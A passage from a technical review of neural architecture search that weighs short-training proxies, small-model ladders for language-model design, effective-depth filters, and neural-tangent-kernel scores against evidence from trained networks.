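However, the observed correlations for all three groups are much higher than the formula gives. The measured SNRs were 0.33 for Mistral and 0.011 for the other two, which correspond to correlations of 0.48 and 0.10 under the formula. Adhikari and colleagues attribute the mismatch for Qwen to the 99% accuracy ceiling.

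The formula also counts any change in spread as noise. Suppose three networks score 70%, 80% and 90% after one epoch and 98%, 98.5% and 99% after 50. The short runs rank them correctly, but the formula gives a correlation of only 0.05. A low SNR is therefore a reason to test a short proxy, but not enough reason to reject it.

In this case, the proxy was hardly necessary for choosing between the finalists, because training all 43 networks for 50 epochs took only about four GPU hours.

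Vysyaraju, Duvvuri and colleagues (2026), in *Layerwise Learning-Rate Scaling in Vision Networks*, tested short training differently, by comparing training recipes within each architecture. Each recipe lowers the learning rate in some parts of the network. For each of six architectures, they took the best, the worst and a random recipe from a one-epoch test and trained them again for ten epochs. The order of the three recipes stayed the same in five architectures and reversed in ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network.

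The size of the effects was less reliable than the order. On average, the recipes beat a single uniform learning rate by 1.9 percentage points after one epoch but trailed it by 2.6 points after ten. ConvNeXt's selected recipe was 2.3 points behind the uniform rate after ten epochs but 3.4 points ahead after 100. When Vysyaraju and colleagues tuned the uniform baseline properly, the recipe fell 2.4 points behind.

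The experiment doesn't compare architectures, so it can't give an error rate for architecture search. But if training length and baseline quality can reverse a comparison within one architecture, they could also reverse one between ConvNeXt and a rival trained with the same recipe.

### Small language models as stand-ins for large ones

Developers of large language models can't train every design at full size, so they compare designs on smaller models. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) tested how much such comparisons can miss. Allen-Zhu's earlier experiments used 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens (words or fragments of words), which is a typical scale for academic research. Most differences between carefully tuned architectures disappeared at that scale. Allen-Zhu then searched for a suitable learning rate for each of 64 models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters,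 and trained each model on 1 to 2 trillion tokens.

At this scale, the differences became measurable. One of the designs adds Canon layers, which let each token directly use information from the three tokens before it. In every setting, the worst Transformer with Canon layers had a higher average score across 13 benchmarks than the best one without them. With 8 billion parameters, Canon layers raised the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge and problem solving, from 60.6% to 62.4%. The model with Canon layers also reached the ordinary Transformer's final score after training on about 30% fewer tokens.

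The earlier experiment therefore produced a tie because it was too insensitive to detect the difference between the designs. Allen-Zhu used more and better training text, and can't tell whether the quantity or the quality revealed the difference.

Even in the large runs, architectures don't have a fixed ranking. GLA5 and GDN2 both store earlier text in a memory of fixed size. GDN2 updates this memory in a more elaborate way, and it led GLA5 at every model size, by up to 1.1 points on the benchmark average. Adding Canon layers to both shrank the gap to 0.3 points or less. Allen-Zhu suggests that GDN2's more elaborate update had mainly been mixing information between neighbouring tokens, which Canon layers do directly. Comparing whole architectures can therefore lead researchers to credit the wrong component.

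The choice of test also matters. In one pair of 8-billion-parameter models, both with Canon layers, GDN2 averaged 67.9% on the benchmarks and the Transformer 67.1%. But when Allen-Zhu placed a person's birth year among 2,000 tokens of unrelated text, GDN2 retrieved it 68.2% of the time and the Transformer 98.2%. A developer who looked only at the average would choose GDN2, which is much worse at finding facts in its input.

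Allen-Zhu's preferred alternative is a set of artificial tasks that each teach and test one skill. In models with fewer than 100 million parameters, these tasks had already predicted the benefit of Canon layers and the near-tie between GLA5 and GDN2. Each run cost a hundredth to a thousandth as much as a run with 8 billion parameters, which costs about $100,000. These results are good evidence that a small experiment can predict a large one if it measures the right skill. However, the same tasks had led to the invention of Canon layers, so predicting the ranking of designs that came from elsewhere would be a stronger test.

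Commercial developers also use small models, but look for a trend across several sizes. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company developed a language model that uses 23.4 billion of its 501 billion parameters for each token. Reflection tested every proposed change on a "ladder" of models with about 0.3 to 6 billion active parameters. It measured

compute efficiency = compute the baseline needs to reach a given loss / compute the changed model needs.

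If a changed model reaches a given loss with 100 units of compute and the baseline needs 110 to reach the same loss, the efficiency is 1.10. Reflection treated differences below 5% as noise and found little signal in models with fewer than 0.5 billion active parameters. It accepted a change only if the gain held reliably across model sizes and the change did not harm stability or results on other tests.

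The finished model matched the performance that Reflection had predicted from the smaller ones. This supports using the ladder to forecast how one chosen design will perform. It is weaker evidence that the ladder ranked the alternatives correctly, because the report doesn't compare them at full size. The ladder also relies mainly on loss, which Allen-Zhu found to be a misleading measure of retrieval. With 8 billion parameters, every fixed-memory model predicted a standard text collection better than the plain Transformer but was worse at recalling facts from its input.

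How far small-scale rankings hold depends on whether a design's advantage changes with scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports that most single changes to a small Transformer's components or training reduced the compute it needed by less than a factor of two, and that only one of the tested changes had an effect that depended on scale. Tests on a small model should rank the others correctly if the measurements are precise enough. But they can badly underrate a design whose advantage grows with scale, so there is good reason to test several sizes.

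Two studies of training data point to other sources of error. *Signal and Noise* (2025) measures "decision accuracy", the share of pairs of datasets that small and large models rank in the same order. It proposes that reversals are more likely when scores are close or the test is noisy, which would also explain why the order of top architectures is so unstable. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) found that small models trained at very low learning rates ranked data mixtures much as large ones did, with Spearman correlations above 0.92, compared with below 0.75 at standard rates.

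A very low learning rate may help less when comparing architectures than when comparing datasets. When only the data varies, every small model has the same architecture, so the same learning rate should suit them about equally well. Different architectures need different learning rates, so a low shared rate still favours some of them.

### Using theory to make trained comparisons fair

Theory can suggest how to train each candidate architecture, and experimenters can then choose between the candidates by their trained accuracy. Theoretical predictions can be less precise for this purpose than for ranking architectures, because a learning rate that is 20% off may hardly change the final accuracy, while a small error in a score can reverse the order of two close candidates. Experimenters can also easily detect a bad prediction by trying a higher and a lower rate and seeing whether the network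 improves.

Chen, Wu and colleagues' rule could save a lot of compute because it requires only one learning-rate search, on a very small network. Trying five learning rates for every NAS-Bench-201 classifier on CIFAR-10 would take a single GPU more than six years. Allen-Zhu's approach of searching separately for each model needs no theory, but it is practical only for a handful of designs.

Reflection uses a comparable rule for size. Its formula lowers the peak learning rate as the number of active parameters and the length of training increase, and raises it with the square root of the batch size. Other things being equal, training on ten times as many tokens roughly halves the rate. Reflection fitted part of the formula to searches on its smaller models and took the remaining exponents from earlier research. Without this adjustment, a change could look worse on a larger model only because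 the learning rate no longer suited that model.

A formula can't fully replace tuning. Vysyaraju and colleagues found that the effect of lowering the learning rate varied eightfold across architectures, and that parameter count, depth, number of layers and type of normalisation did not predict the differences. They did not test the sum over paths, and they measured sensitivity to the learning rate, not the best rate. Still, their result is a reason to use the path formula as a starting point and to try several rates on the shortlisted architectures.

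The baseline should be trained under the same conditions as the new design. When Vysyaraju and colleagues compared the accuracies of new recipes with those stored in a public collection of models, one recipe appeared to gain 9.0 points. After they retrained the baseline to match, that recipe was 3.9 points worse. Across their comparisons, only about a fifth of an apparent gain remained after retraining, although they warn that this fraction may differ on other platforms.

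The fair way to compare networks depends on how people will use the result. A company that will train the chosen network with a fixed recipe should compare candidates under that recipe, since fitting the recipe poorly is a real disadvantage. A researcher who wants to know which wiring is better should give each network a suitable learning rate and enough training, and repeat the runs with several random seeds.

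## The case for using theory only to discard weak candidates

Giving every candidate a suitable learning rate, enough training and several random seeds is practical only for a short list. Some researchers therefore use theory to shorten the list and another test to make the final choice. They can use a bound to exclude bad networks even if it is too loose to identify the best one.

Discarding weak candidates requires less precision from the theory than ranking all of them. The best cells in NAS-Bench-201 differ by a few tenths of a percentage point on CIFAR-10, while the all-skip cell that DARTS chose is 40 points behind them. A crude measure might detect a 40-point gap even if it cannot detect one of 0.2 points.

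The path rule is also better for excluding networks than for selecting them, because a low value rules out a good guarantee but a high value does not ensure one. However, a network with a poor guarantee may still train well, so experiments are needed to show that the discarded networks are bad.

### Effective depth and effective width

Chen and colleagues do not filter by the bound itself. They found it hard to compare networks with the full formula, partly because the number of paths and the number of learned layers on each path cannot vary independently. Instead, they reduce the wiring to two numbers:

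effective depth = average number of learned layers per path

effective width = number of paths with at least one learned layer / effective depth

Convolutions of any filter size and fully connected layers count as learned layers. Skip connections and pooling count as zero. A layer that lies on two paths counts once for each path.

The sequential network from the earlier comparison has one path with three learned layers, so its effective depth is 3 and its effective width is 1/3. The parallel network has three paths with one learned layer each, so its depth is 1 and its width is 3. The mixed network has four paths, with zero, one, two and two learned layers, so its depth is 5/4 = 1.25. Three of those paths contain a learned layer, so its width is 3/1.25 = 2.4.

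### A filter that keeps the middle

Chen and colleagues' filter keeps an architecture only if its effective depth and effective width both fall in the middle half of their possible ranges in the search space. In NAS-Bench-201, excluding cells with no learnable parameters, effective depth runs from 0.25 to 3 and effective width from 0.33 to 4, so the filter keeps cells with a depth of 1.6 ± 0.7 and a width of 2.2 ± 0.9.

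The table shows the filter applied to the three networks and three other wirings. The values of λ come from the path rule for two uncorrelated inputs.

| Network | Learned layers on each path | λ | Effective depth | Effective width | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 3 | 0.395 | 3 | 0.33 | rejects |
| Parallel | 1, 1, 1 | 2.045 | 1 | 3 | keeps |
| Mixed | 0, 1, 2, 2 | 2.694 | 1.25 | 2.4 | keeps |
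| Highest bound with three learned layers and three skip connections | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 3.045 | 0.75 | 4 | rejects |
| Learned layers on all six edges | 1, 2, 2, 3 | 2.089 | 2 | 2 | keeps |
| Two learned layers in a row beside a skip connection | 0, 2 | 1.506 | 1 | 1 | rejects |

The filter rejects the sequential network, which also has a low bound, but it rejects all four wirings that tie for the highest bound too, because they are too wide and too shallow. The convergence theorem gives a reason to avoid long, narrow networks, but none to avoid very wide, shallow ones.

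The reason for cutting both ends is empirical. Chen and colleagues grouped NAS-Bench-201 cells by effective depth and width and compared the groups' accuracies on the benchmark's three datasets. They did the same on CIFAR-10 with 24,827 trained networks from the NDS collections. In all four comparisons, groups with an extreme depth or width had low average accuracy, and accuracy varied a lot within those groups.

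The large variation matters for a filter because a group with a low average may still include some good networks. If the variation were small, such a group would contain nothing worth keeping.

Chen and colleagues also report a positive correlation between accuracy and the two measures taken together in all four comparisons. This adds little, because they use the coefficient of multiple correlation, which cannot be negative. The coefficient also measures linear fit, so it would partly miss a pattern in which accuracy is low at both extremes.

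To compare wirings fairly, they included only NAS-Bench-201 cells with exactly three convolutions on the six edges and, from the larger spaces, only networks with five convolutions on ten edges. But they apply the filter to cells with any number of convolutions. *Are Neural Architecture Search Benchmarks Well Designed?* (Lopes, Degardin and Alexandre, 2023) found that convolutions affect accuracy more than any other operation in the benchmarks it studied, so many of the best cells may have more than three. Fortunately, the filter keeps every cell with six convolutions, and every cell with five convolutions and one skip connection or pooling operation.

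### What the filter does to a search

Chen and colleagues added the filter to three search methods on NAS-Bench-201: the training-free NAS-WOT and TE-NAS, and FP-NAS, which trains during the search. The table gives the average test accuracy and standard deviation over three runs, before and after adding the filter:

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Reduced ImageNet | GPU seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
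| NAS-WOT | 92.81 ± 0.99 | 69.48 ± 1.70 | 43.10 ± 3.16 | 30 |
| NAS-WOT with filter | 92.98 ± 0.78 | 69.86 ± 1.24 | 43.44 ± 2.64 | 18 (−40.2%) |
| TE-NAS | 93.9 ± 0.47 | 71.24 ± 0.56 | 42.38 ± 0.46 | 1,558 |
| TE-NAS with filter | 93.6 ± 0.37 | 71.26 ± 0.77 | 44.38 ± 0.76 | 1,077 (−30.9%) |
| FP-NAS | 77.4 ± 16.6 | 64.7 ± 5.3 | 26.7 ± 10.4 | 4,837 |
| FP-NAS with filter | 93.3 ± 0.3 | 70.8 ± 0.4 | 44.5 ± 1.4 | 2,612 (−46.0%) |

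The filter saved time in every case and rarely reduced accuracy. The only loss, 0.3 points for TE-NAS on CIFAR-10, is smaller than the spread between runs. NAS-WOT's three gains are also smaller than that spread, but TE-NAS's 2-point gain on the reduced ImageNet is larger.

FP-NAS gained the most from the filter. Its spread of 16.6 points on CIFAR-10 means that at least one of the three runs went badly wrong, and with the filter the spread fell to 0.3. A filter against bad architectures should mainly help searches that sometimes select them, as happened here. The filter would also have rejected the all-skip cell, whose effective depth is zero.

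The time savings are small in absolute terms, at 12 seconds for NAS-WOT, eight minutes for TE-NAS and 37 minutes for FP-NAS. Each is less than the time it takes to train one NAS-Bench-201 classifier on CIFAR-10. NAS-WOT scores a random sample of cells, so scoring 40% fewer would also save 40% of its time. A comparison with that smaller random sample would show how much it matters which cells are discarded.

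None of the filtered methods clearly beats random search with training on any of the three datasets. The filter removes some bad outcomes but doesn't make the scores more useful for choosing among the remaining cells.

Chen and colleagues also searched the DARTS space for an ImageNet network. The filter cut NAS-WOT's search time by about 17% and TE-NAS's by 41%. The error fell from 26.2% to 25.9% for NAS-WOT and from 24.5% to 24.2% for TE-NAS. The filter seems harmless there too, but the drops in error could be noise, because the spread between the filtered runs was 0.3 to 0.4 points.

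The exact cut-offs hardly matter, at least for NAS-WOT on CIFAR-100. Average accuracy was 69.51% when the filter kept the middle three quarters of each range, 69.86% for the middle half and 69.97% for the middle quarter. All three averages are within the range over which the unfiltered result varied between runs.

### Good designs that a filter discards

The main objection is that a filter can discard a good design that looks unusual, and the search will not reveal the mistake. The filter in NAS-Bench-201 discards one good design that is not unusual, the residual block from the widely used ResNet family. This block has two convolutions in a row beside a skip connection, and its effective width is 1, below the filter's minimum of 1.3.

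Dong and Yang gave their cells four nodes so that the search space could include residual blocks like those in ResNet. ResNet reaches 93.97% on CIFAR-10, only 0.4 points below the best cell in the space, and they found no better cell with the same number of parameters. On the other two datasets, ResNet does slightly worse than the average result of random search.

By Chen and colleagues' definitions, the filter keeps 6,256 of the 15,625 cells and rejects the other 60%. A much simpler check would exclude 1,983 of the rejected cells, because they have no learned layer on any path from input to output. The case for the filter depends on the other 7,386 rejected cells, which include the residual block.

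Discarding a good cell does little harm if the search space contains many others that are nearly as good. Lopes and colleagues found that architectures in NAS-Bench-101 and NAS-Bench-201 cluster near the top of the accuracy range. The clustering is stronger on the two CIFAR datasets than on the reduced ImageNet. Accuracy on these benchmarks is therefore weak evidence of how much accuracy the same filter would lose in a space with only a few good designs.

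In *Adaptive Conformal Filtering for Hardware-Aware Neural Architecture Search*, Brandimarte, Aranjuelo and colleagues (2026) filter out weak candidates without using convergence theory. They score each candidate by its accuracy after brief training, minus penalties for networks that are slow or use a lot of memory. A small model predicts this score, and the filter adds a safety margin to the prediction. If even this optimistic estimate falls below a threshold, the filter discards the candidate.

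In three families of small networks, the filters skipped 25–50% of the evaluations, and most still found the same best network as an unfiltered search. But in the ResNet-like family, one filter discarded the best network, so the highest accuracy it found was 48.1%, against 50.5% for the others. In the other two families, the same filter lost at most about 0.2 points, because other networks were almost as good as the best.

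Brandimarte and colleagues also counted the good cells that filters discarded on NAS-Bench-201. The filters learned from 12-epoch results on CIFAR-100, and a cell was considered good if its score after 200 epochs was above the median. When the filters skipped 40% of the candidates, they lost roughly 30–40% of the good ones. Skipping 40% at random would lose 40% of them, so the filters did little better than chance. Better predictions of the 12-epoch scores would hardly have helped, since ranking the candidates by their true scores lost only 2.6 percentage points fewer good cells on average. The search proposed better cells as it went along, which probably left few bad ones to discard.

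A badly placed threshold did far more damage. Scores after 12 epochs are much lower than after 200, although the two rank the cells similarly, with a Spearman correlation of 0.874. Despite this high correlation, filters that used the same margin for every candidate discarded 83–99% of the good cells when Brandimarte and colleagues applied the threshold for full training to the 12-epoch results.

This concern also applies to Chen and colleagues' filter, because its cut-offs come from the range of possible wirings, not from measured accuracy. They limit their claim to complete search spaces, where any two nodes can be connected and nobody has ruled out particular wirings in advance. If a designer has already removed the worst chains and the emptiest cells, the outer parts of the range may contain mostly good networks, and keeping only the middle half would discard them for no benefit.

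Researchers are still proposing filters of this kind. *The Effective Depth Paradox* (2026) defines effective depth differently, using gradients, and suggests that this measure could be used to remove networks with "shattered" (noise-like) gradients before full training. Anyone who tries this should also train a random sample of the rejected networks, since that is the only direct way to find out whether the filter discards good ones.

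### Letting cheap scores guide the training

A search can also use cheap scores without discarding anything for good. ZAPS, the method that Touayouch and colleagues propose, combines training-free scores with the wiring of each cell and the accuracies of a limited number of trained networks. With a budget of 200 trainings on NAS-Bench-201, it works as follows:

1. It picks six of 13 available scores, passing over any that nearly duplicates one already chosen. For example, it never uses both the number of weights and the number of arithmetic operations, which have a correlation of 0.996.
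2. It trains 50 cells. Half come from the 30% of the space with the best combined scores, and half from the whole space. In both cases, ZAPS spreads its choices out so that they are not all alike.
3. It fits three prediction models to the results, using each cell's ranks on the scores and the operation on each of its six edges.
4. It trains the 75 cells with the highest predicted accuracy plus half the disagreement between the models. It then refits the models and trains another 75.

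The disagreement term makes the search train some cells for which the models' predictions differ. Training these cells, along with those in the first sample that were drawn from the whole space, can reveal that the scores have underrated a type of cell, which a fixed filter cannot do.

In 200 runs on CIFAR-10, ZAPS trained 52.3% of the true top 100 cells on average. The best rival search, a general-purpose optimiser called TPE, trained 35.4% of them. ZAPS's results also varied less between runs, with a standard deviation of 6.1 points against 15.0. Touayouch and colleagues then removed or replaced parts of the method to see what each contributed:

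| Version | Top-100 recovery, CIFAR-10 | Top-100 recovery, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Full ZAPS | 52.3% | 65.8% |
| Prediction models without the wiring | 47.8% | 58.7% |
| First sample guided by all 13 scores | 40.8% | 53.0% |
| First sample chosen at random | 36.7% | 43.2% |
| Prediction models without the scores | 31.1% | 43.4% |
| TPE | 35.4% | 50.5% |

Removing the scores from the prediction models lowered performance on CIFAR-10 by 21.2 points, while removing the wiring lowered it by only 4.5. The scores' full contribution may be larger, because they still guided the first sample after being removed from the models. This is good evidence that scores that are quick to compute can make a small training budget more effective, even if they cannot replace training.

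It is much weaker evidence for convergence theory. None of the six chosen scores is a convergence-rate bound, and one is just the number of weights. Effective depth and width would probably add little, because both are calculated from the wiring, which is already an input to the prediction models.

The advantage also depends on the goal and the number of networks trained. ZAPS and BANANAS, a search that predicts accuracy from the wiring, both found the single best CIFAR-10 cell in about 78% of runs, so ZAPS has no clear lead on that goal. On CIFAR-100, ZAPS's lead in top-100 recovery shrank from about 15 points with 200 trainings to 0.6 with 500. But on a sample of 9,781 NAS-Bench-101 networks, its lead over TPE grew from 13 points to 26 over the same range, so scores that take little compute can stay useful for longer in a harder search space. Touayouch and colleagues took all the accuracies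 from existing tables, and nobody has yet shown that the method saves time when the networks have to be trained.

The scores may also be less useful outside image classification. In *QuaNAS*, Satria, Sunaryono and colleagues (2026) tested searches on 12 new datasets of images, time series, text and tables, with a budget of 100 short training runs. They measured regret, which is 0 when a search has found the best candidate and about 1 when its best find is no better than the median. Averaged over the whole search, regret was 0.226 when they trained the candidates with the best average rank on seven scores, and 0.224 when they searched at random.

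Despite this tie, the results differed greatly between types of data. The scores beat random search on all six image and time-series datasets, often by a wide margin, but did worse on all three text datasets and two of the three tabular ones. On one set of product reviews, the regret was 0.695 with the scores and 0.149 with random search. Keeping only the top-scoring networks on that dataset would have removed many of the best candidates.

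QuaNAS itself starts from design choices that worked in earlier searches on other datasets, and uses the scores as a secondary guide. Removing the scores raised its average regret of 0.058 by 0.021, which was not statistically significant. Removing the knowledge from earlier searches raised it by 0.041, which was significant. Someone who has records of earlier searches in the same space should therefore probably use those first. Without such records, it makes sense to train a few dozen varied networks and check that the scores agree with their accuracies before using the scores to discard candidates.

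## Do the bounds describe the networks people train?

Checking a score against trained networks matters more when the theorem behind the score does not clearly cover those networks. The path rule of Chen and colleagues comes from a convergence theorem, but it does not calculate exactly what the theorem requires, and the theorem's conditions are far from those in the benchmarks.

### Upper limits and actual eigenvalues

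The theorem guarantees faster training when a network's smallest eigenvalue, λ, is larger, but the path rule gives only an upper limit on λ. If the limit is 1 for one network and 2 for another, the actual values could be 0.9 and 0.1. Chen and colleagues prove the order of the limits for their sequential, parallel and mixed networks, but they don't prove that the eigenvalues follow the same order.

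Three training examples are enough to show the difference. Suppose the inputs are arrows of length 1 in a plane, at angles of 0°, 45° and 90°. The path rule uses only the most similar pair, which has a correlation of 0.71. The table compares its limits with the smallest eigenvalues of the full three-by-three matrices, calculated with the same simplifications:

| Network | Limit from the path rule | Actual λ | Actual λ divided by number of paths |
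|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 0.179 | 0.103 | 0.103 |
| Parallel | 0.734 | 0.237 | 0.079 |
| Mixed | 0.953 | 0.295 | 0.074 |

The actual eigenvalues are in the same order as the limits, but the parallel network's lead over the sequential one shrinks from about fourfold to 2.3-fold. Dividing by the number of paths, which removes the effect of size, reverses the order completely.

The limits are misleading here because they compare only two examples at a time. The middle arrow is a multiple of the sum of the other two, so the smallest eigenvalue of the raw inputs' kernel matrix is zero. ReLU layers break this linear dependence, and three layers break it more thoroughly than one. Depth can therefore help separate a larger set of examples even though it makes any two of them more alike.

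A path with only skip connections passes on the raw kernel matrix, so it adds nothing in that direction, even though it raises the path rule's limit. The same problem arises with real images, such as those in CIFAR-10. Each image has 3,072 numbers, so the raw kernel matrix for 50,000 images has at least 46,928 zero eigenvalues. The path rule's highest-scoring graph, which has skip connections on every edge, would have a λ of exactly zero on this dataset.

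### Size and learning rate

Even a ranking by exact eigenvalues would favour networks with many paths, because every path makes the kernel matrix larger. In the original comparison of the three networks, removing this effect moved the parallel network just ahead of the mixed one.

The theorem's limit on the learning rate also penalises networks with many paths. It is proportional to λ/P² for a network with P paths, which gives 0.395 for the sequential network, 0.227 for the parallel one and 0.168 for the mixed one. A shared rate that meets all three limits is at most 43% of the sequential network's limit, so it restricts that network most.

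In practice, batch normalisation may remove much of the advantage of larger signals. In NAS-Bench-201, it follows every convolution and gives each channel a standard average and spread, so tripling the convolution's input leaves the normalised output practically unchanged. If parallel paths lead in the ranking partly because their signals add up to a larger one, that part of the lead may disappear in these networks.

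### The width requirement

The theorem's width requirement is (NP)⁴/λ⁴, where N is the number of training examples. For the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, N⁴ alone is 6.25 × 10^18, while the networks in Chen and colleagues' speed test had 1,024 neurons per layer. Even ignoring the other factors, that width would be enough for only five training examples.

The width requirement is a sufficient condition, and a better proof could show that a much smaller width is enough. *On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks* (Wenger, Dangel and Kristiadi, 2023) cites a later result that lowers the required width to roughly N by following training only up to a stopping time. That would still be about 50 times the width in the speed test.

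Bahri and colleagues give a more practical guide for fully connected networks. One training step changes the NTK by an amount that scales with depth divided by width, or more exactly with the sum of 1/width over the layers. For three layers of 1,024 neurons, this sum is about 0.003, so the networks in the speed test may have behaved much as the theory predicts even though they didn't meet the formal requirement.

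The benchmark networks are probably much further from the theory. A NAS-Bench-201 network has five cells with 16 channels, five with 32 and five with 64. If each cell is a chain of three convolutions, the sum is about 1.6, more than 500 times as large. This comparison is rough because the formula was not derived for convolutions, but it suggests the speed test was an unusually favourable case.

Wenger and colleagues tested whether networks meet the conditions of a related theorem about natural gradient descent, which in theory converges faster than ordinary gradient descent. The first condition is that the NTK's smallest eigenvalue is above zero at the start of training. The second is that the gradients change little, by at most one sixth of the square root of that eigenvalue, when the weights move as far as training might take them.

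The networks met the first condition easily. In the fully connected networks, the smallest eigenvalue rose sharply at a width of about 500, and wide residual networks (WideResNets) met the condition even at small widths.

None of the networks met the second condition at any width. A shallow network with 10 million neurons failed it even with only 16 training examples. WideResNets missed it by many orders of magnitude on 400 CIFAR-10 images, and using more images made the result worse. Extra width helps only slowly. In theory, the change in the shallow network's gradients shrinks with the sixth root of the width, so a tenfold improvement takes a million times as many neurons.

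An untrained network can therefore have a satisfactory smallest eigenvalue even when the rest of the convergence argument fails. Wenger and colleagues checked random weights at the relevant distance, not the weights that training reaches, so their test doesn't rule out the guaranteed rates. But if these networks do converge at those rates, the theorem doesn't explain why.

### What the theorem leaves out

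The training recipe also differs from the one in the theorem:

| | Convergence theorem | Typical image classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | Squared error | Cross-entropy |
| Data for each step | Whole training set | Random batch |
| Learning rate | Small and constant | Much larger at first, then falling |
| Other components | None | Momentum, weight decay, batch normalisation |

Several of these differences move the weights further from their starting values, but the proof works only if they stay close. Cross-entropy, which penalises a network for giving the correct class a low probability, approaches zero only if the outputs keep growing. Weight decay pulls all the weights towards zero. *Mathematical Models of Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2020) reports experiments in which momentum and large learning rates increased the distance between the starting and final weights. They also improved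 the networks' performance, leaving a significant gap between the networks and their NTK approximations.

Scores that treat the NTK as constant, such as TE-NAS's, depend on even stronger assumptions. *Issues with Neural Tangent Kernel Approach to Neural Networks* (2025) lists them: infinitely wide layers, extra scaling factors in the network, an infinitesimal learning rate, unlimited training time and weights that hardly change.

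Bahri and colleagues show what a large learning rate can do in a very simple case. Their network has one hidden layer of width n, no activation function, and one training example with a target of 0. The kernel matrix is then a single number, λ. If the output is f, each step of gradient descent gives

new f = f × (1 − ηλ + η²f²/n)

new λ = λ + (ηf²/n) × (ηλ − 4).

In an infinitely wide network the terms with n vanish, so λ never changes and training converges if η is below 2/λ. A finite network can also converge at learning rates between 2/λ and 4/λ, but only because λ falls during training. Suppose n = 1,000, f = 1, λ = 3 and η = 1. The output grows to a magnitude of about 26 over six steps and then shrinks towards zero. By the end, λ is about 0.24, so a score taken before training would be about 12 times too high. Bahri and colleagues report the same process at large learning rates in wide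 networks with various architectures and datasets.

### Kernel scores outside NAS-Bench-201

If the theory describes ordinary networks badly, scores based on it should be unreliable across search spaces. Mok, Na and colleagues (2022), in *Demystifying the Neural Tangent Kernel from a Practical Perspective*, checked this for three scores measured on untrained networks:

- The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared eigenvalues.
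- The mean is the average of all the entries in the kernel matrix. A method called KNAS uses it.
- The negative condition number is TE-NAS's score with the sign changed, so that higher is better.

The Frobenius norm is also an upper bound on the smallest eigenvalue, but a poor substitute for it. A kernel with eigenvalues 1.6 and 0.4 has a norm of 1.65. One with eigenvalues 1.99 and 0.01 has a larger norm, 1.99, although its smallest eigenvalue is 40 times smaller.

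Mok and colleagues sampled 1,000 architectures from each search space and compared the scores with final test accuracy. On NAS-Bench-201 they reproduced the good results that earlier papers had reported for the mean and the condition number. Agreement was much weaker elsewhere, as these values of Kendall's tau show:

| Search space | Frobenius norm | Mean | Negative condition number |
|---|---|---|---|
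| NAS-Bench-101 | −0.022 | −0.023 | 0.094 |
| NDS, DARTS | 0.234 | 0.062 | 0.145 |
| NDS, ENAS | 0.065 | 0.037 | 0.162 |
| NDS, NASNet | −0.073 | −0.075 | 0.146 |
| NDS, Amoeba | 0.157 | 0.158 | 0.013 |

The condition number has the right sign in all five spaces, but it orders only 51–58% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% for random guessing. In the first TE-NAS paper, the figure for NAS-Bench-201 was about 71%.

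In a further test on NAS-Bench-201, Mok and colleagues divided the architectures into tenths by accuracy and repeatedly drew 100 from each. The results raised more doubts, because the correlations within most tenths varied a lot from draw to draw. Some of this variation is chance, since tau typically varies by about 0.07 in samples of 100 even when two rankings are unrelated.

They also tried three ways of drawing the random starting weights. With plain Gaussian weights, the correlations for the Frobenius norm and the mean fell to almost zero, while the correlation for the condition number largely remained. This surprised them because the theory assumes Gaussian weights.

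Batch normalisation caused a similar problem. The condition number generally worked better with fixed statistics, and the other two scores worked better with statistics from the current batch. The theory gives no reason to choose either, so a user can find the better setting only by comparing the scores with trained networks.

These results are strong evidence against relying on the three scores in an unfamiliar search space. They are weaker evidence against the convergence theorems, because the theorems concern training speed and the results measure accuracy. Mok and colleagues also did not test the path rule.

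### Why a changing kernel undermines a score

A kernel score describes all of training only if the kernel stays the same. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that the gradients that make up the NTK remain nearly fixed in the very wide limit, so the network learns by combining features it had at the start.

Consider two photographs of cats and two of dogs. Before training, a network might treat every pair of images as equally similar. After some training, it treats images of the same animal as more similar and images of different animals as less similar:

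| | Before training | After some training |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity within a class | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Similarity between classes | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Eigenvalue for telling cats from dogs | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Smallest eigenvalue | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Condition number | 7 | 13 |

The network now learns to tell cats from dogs 2.5 times as fast. But the smallest eigenvalue has halved and the condition number has nearly doubled, because the network has become slower at telling one cat from another, which the task doesn't require. Both scores have got worse even though the kernel now suits the task better.

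Mok and colleagues tracked how the kernel changed during training in five random NAS-Bench-201 networks. Its correlation with the starting kernel fell rapidly in the first few epochs and then levelled off, and the kernel changed more on harder datasets. The sample was small, and the measurements used a single validation image. Still, the changes came early, so even a short training run would make the starting kernel out of date.

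### Label-gradient alignment

Mok and colleagues propose a score that uses the labels, called label-gradient alignment (LGA). It is the correlation between the entries of the kernel matrix and those of a label matrix, which has 1 where two images share a class and −1 where they don't. In the example with cats and dogs, LGA rises from 0.58 to 0.96.

On NAS-Bench-201, LGA was the only one of the four scores whose correlation with final accuracy improved steadily over the first ten epochs on all three datasets. To see why, Mok and colleagues compared groups of 200 networks with high, middling and low final accuracy. LGA rose sharply in the high group, rose slightly in the middle group and stayed flat in the low group, where average accuracy was 11.55%. The other scores also changed, but their changes did not separate the groups.

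After one epoch, LGA had a tau of 0.308 on NAS-Bench-101 and 0.357 to 0.416 in the four NDS spaces. These scores are clearly better than those from untrained networks, but LGA still puts about 30–35% of pairs in the wrong order.

LGA also worked for architecture search. Mok and colleagues trained 100 random NAS-Bench-201 networks for five epochs and picked the one with the highest LGA. The chosen networks averaged 94.03% accuracy on CIFAR-10, 71.56% on CIFAR-100 and 46.30% on the reduced ImageNet. Random search with full training got 93.63%, 71.28% and 44.88%, and took 40 times as long on CIFAR-10. In six other search spaces, picking the network with the highest LGA among 500 after three epochs gave accuracies of 92.2–94.4%, while picking by the condition number before training gave 87.2–92.5%.

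These comparisons give LGA an advantage, because the other scores in the six-space test came from untrained networks. Comparing LGA with validation accuracy after the same three epochs would show whether the kernel adds anything to ordinary short training.

### Does a ranking need an accurate theory?

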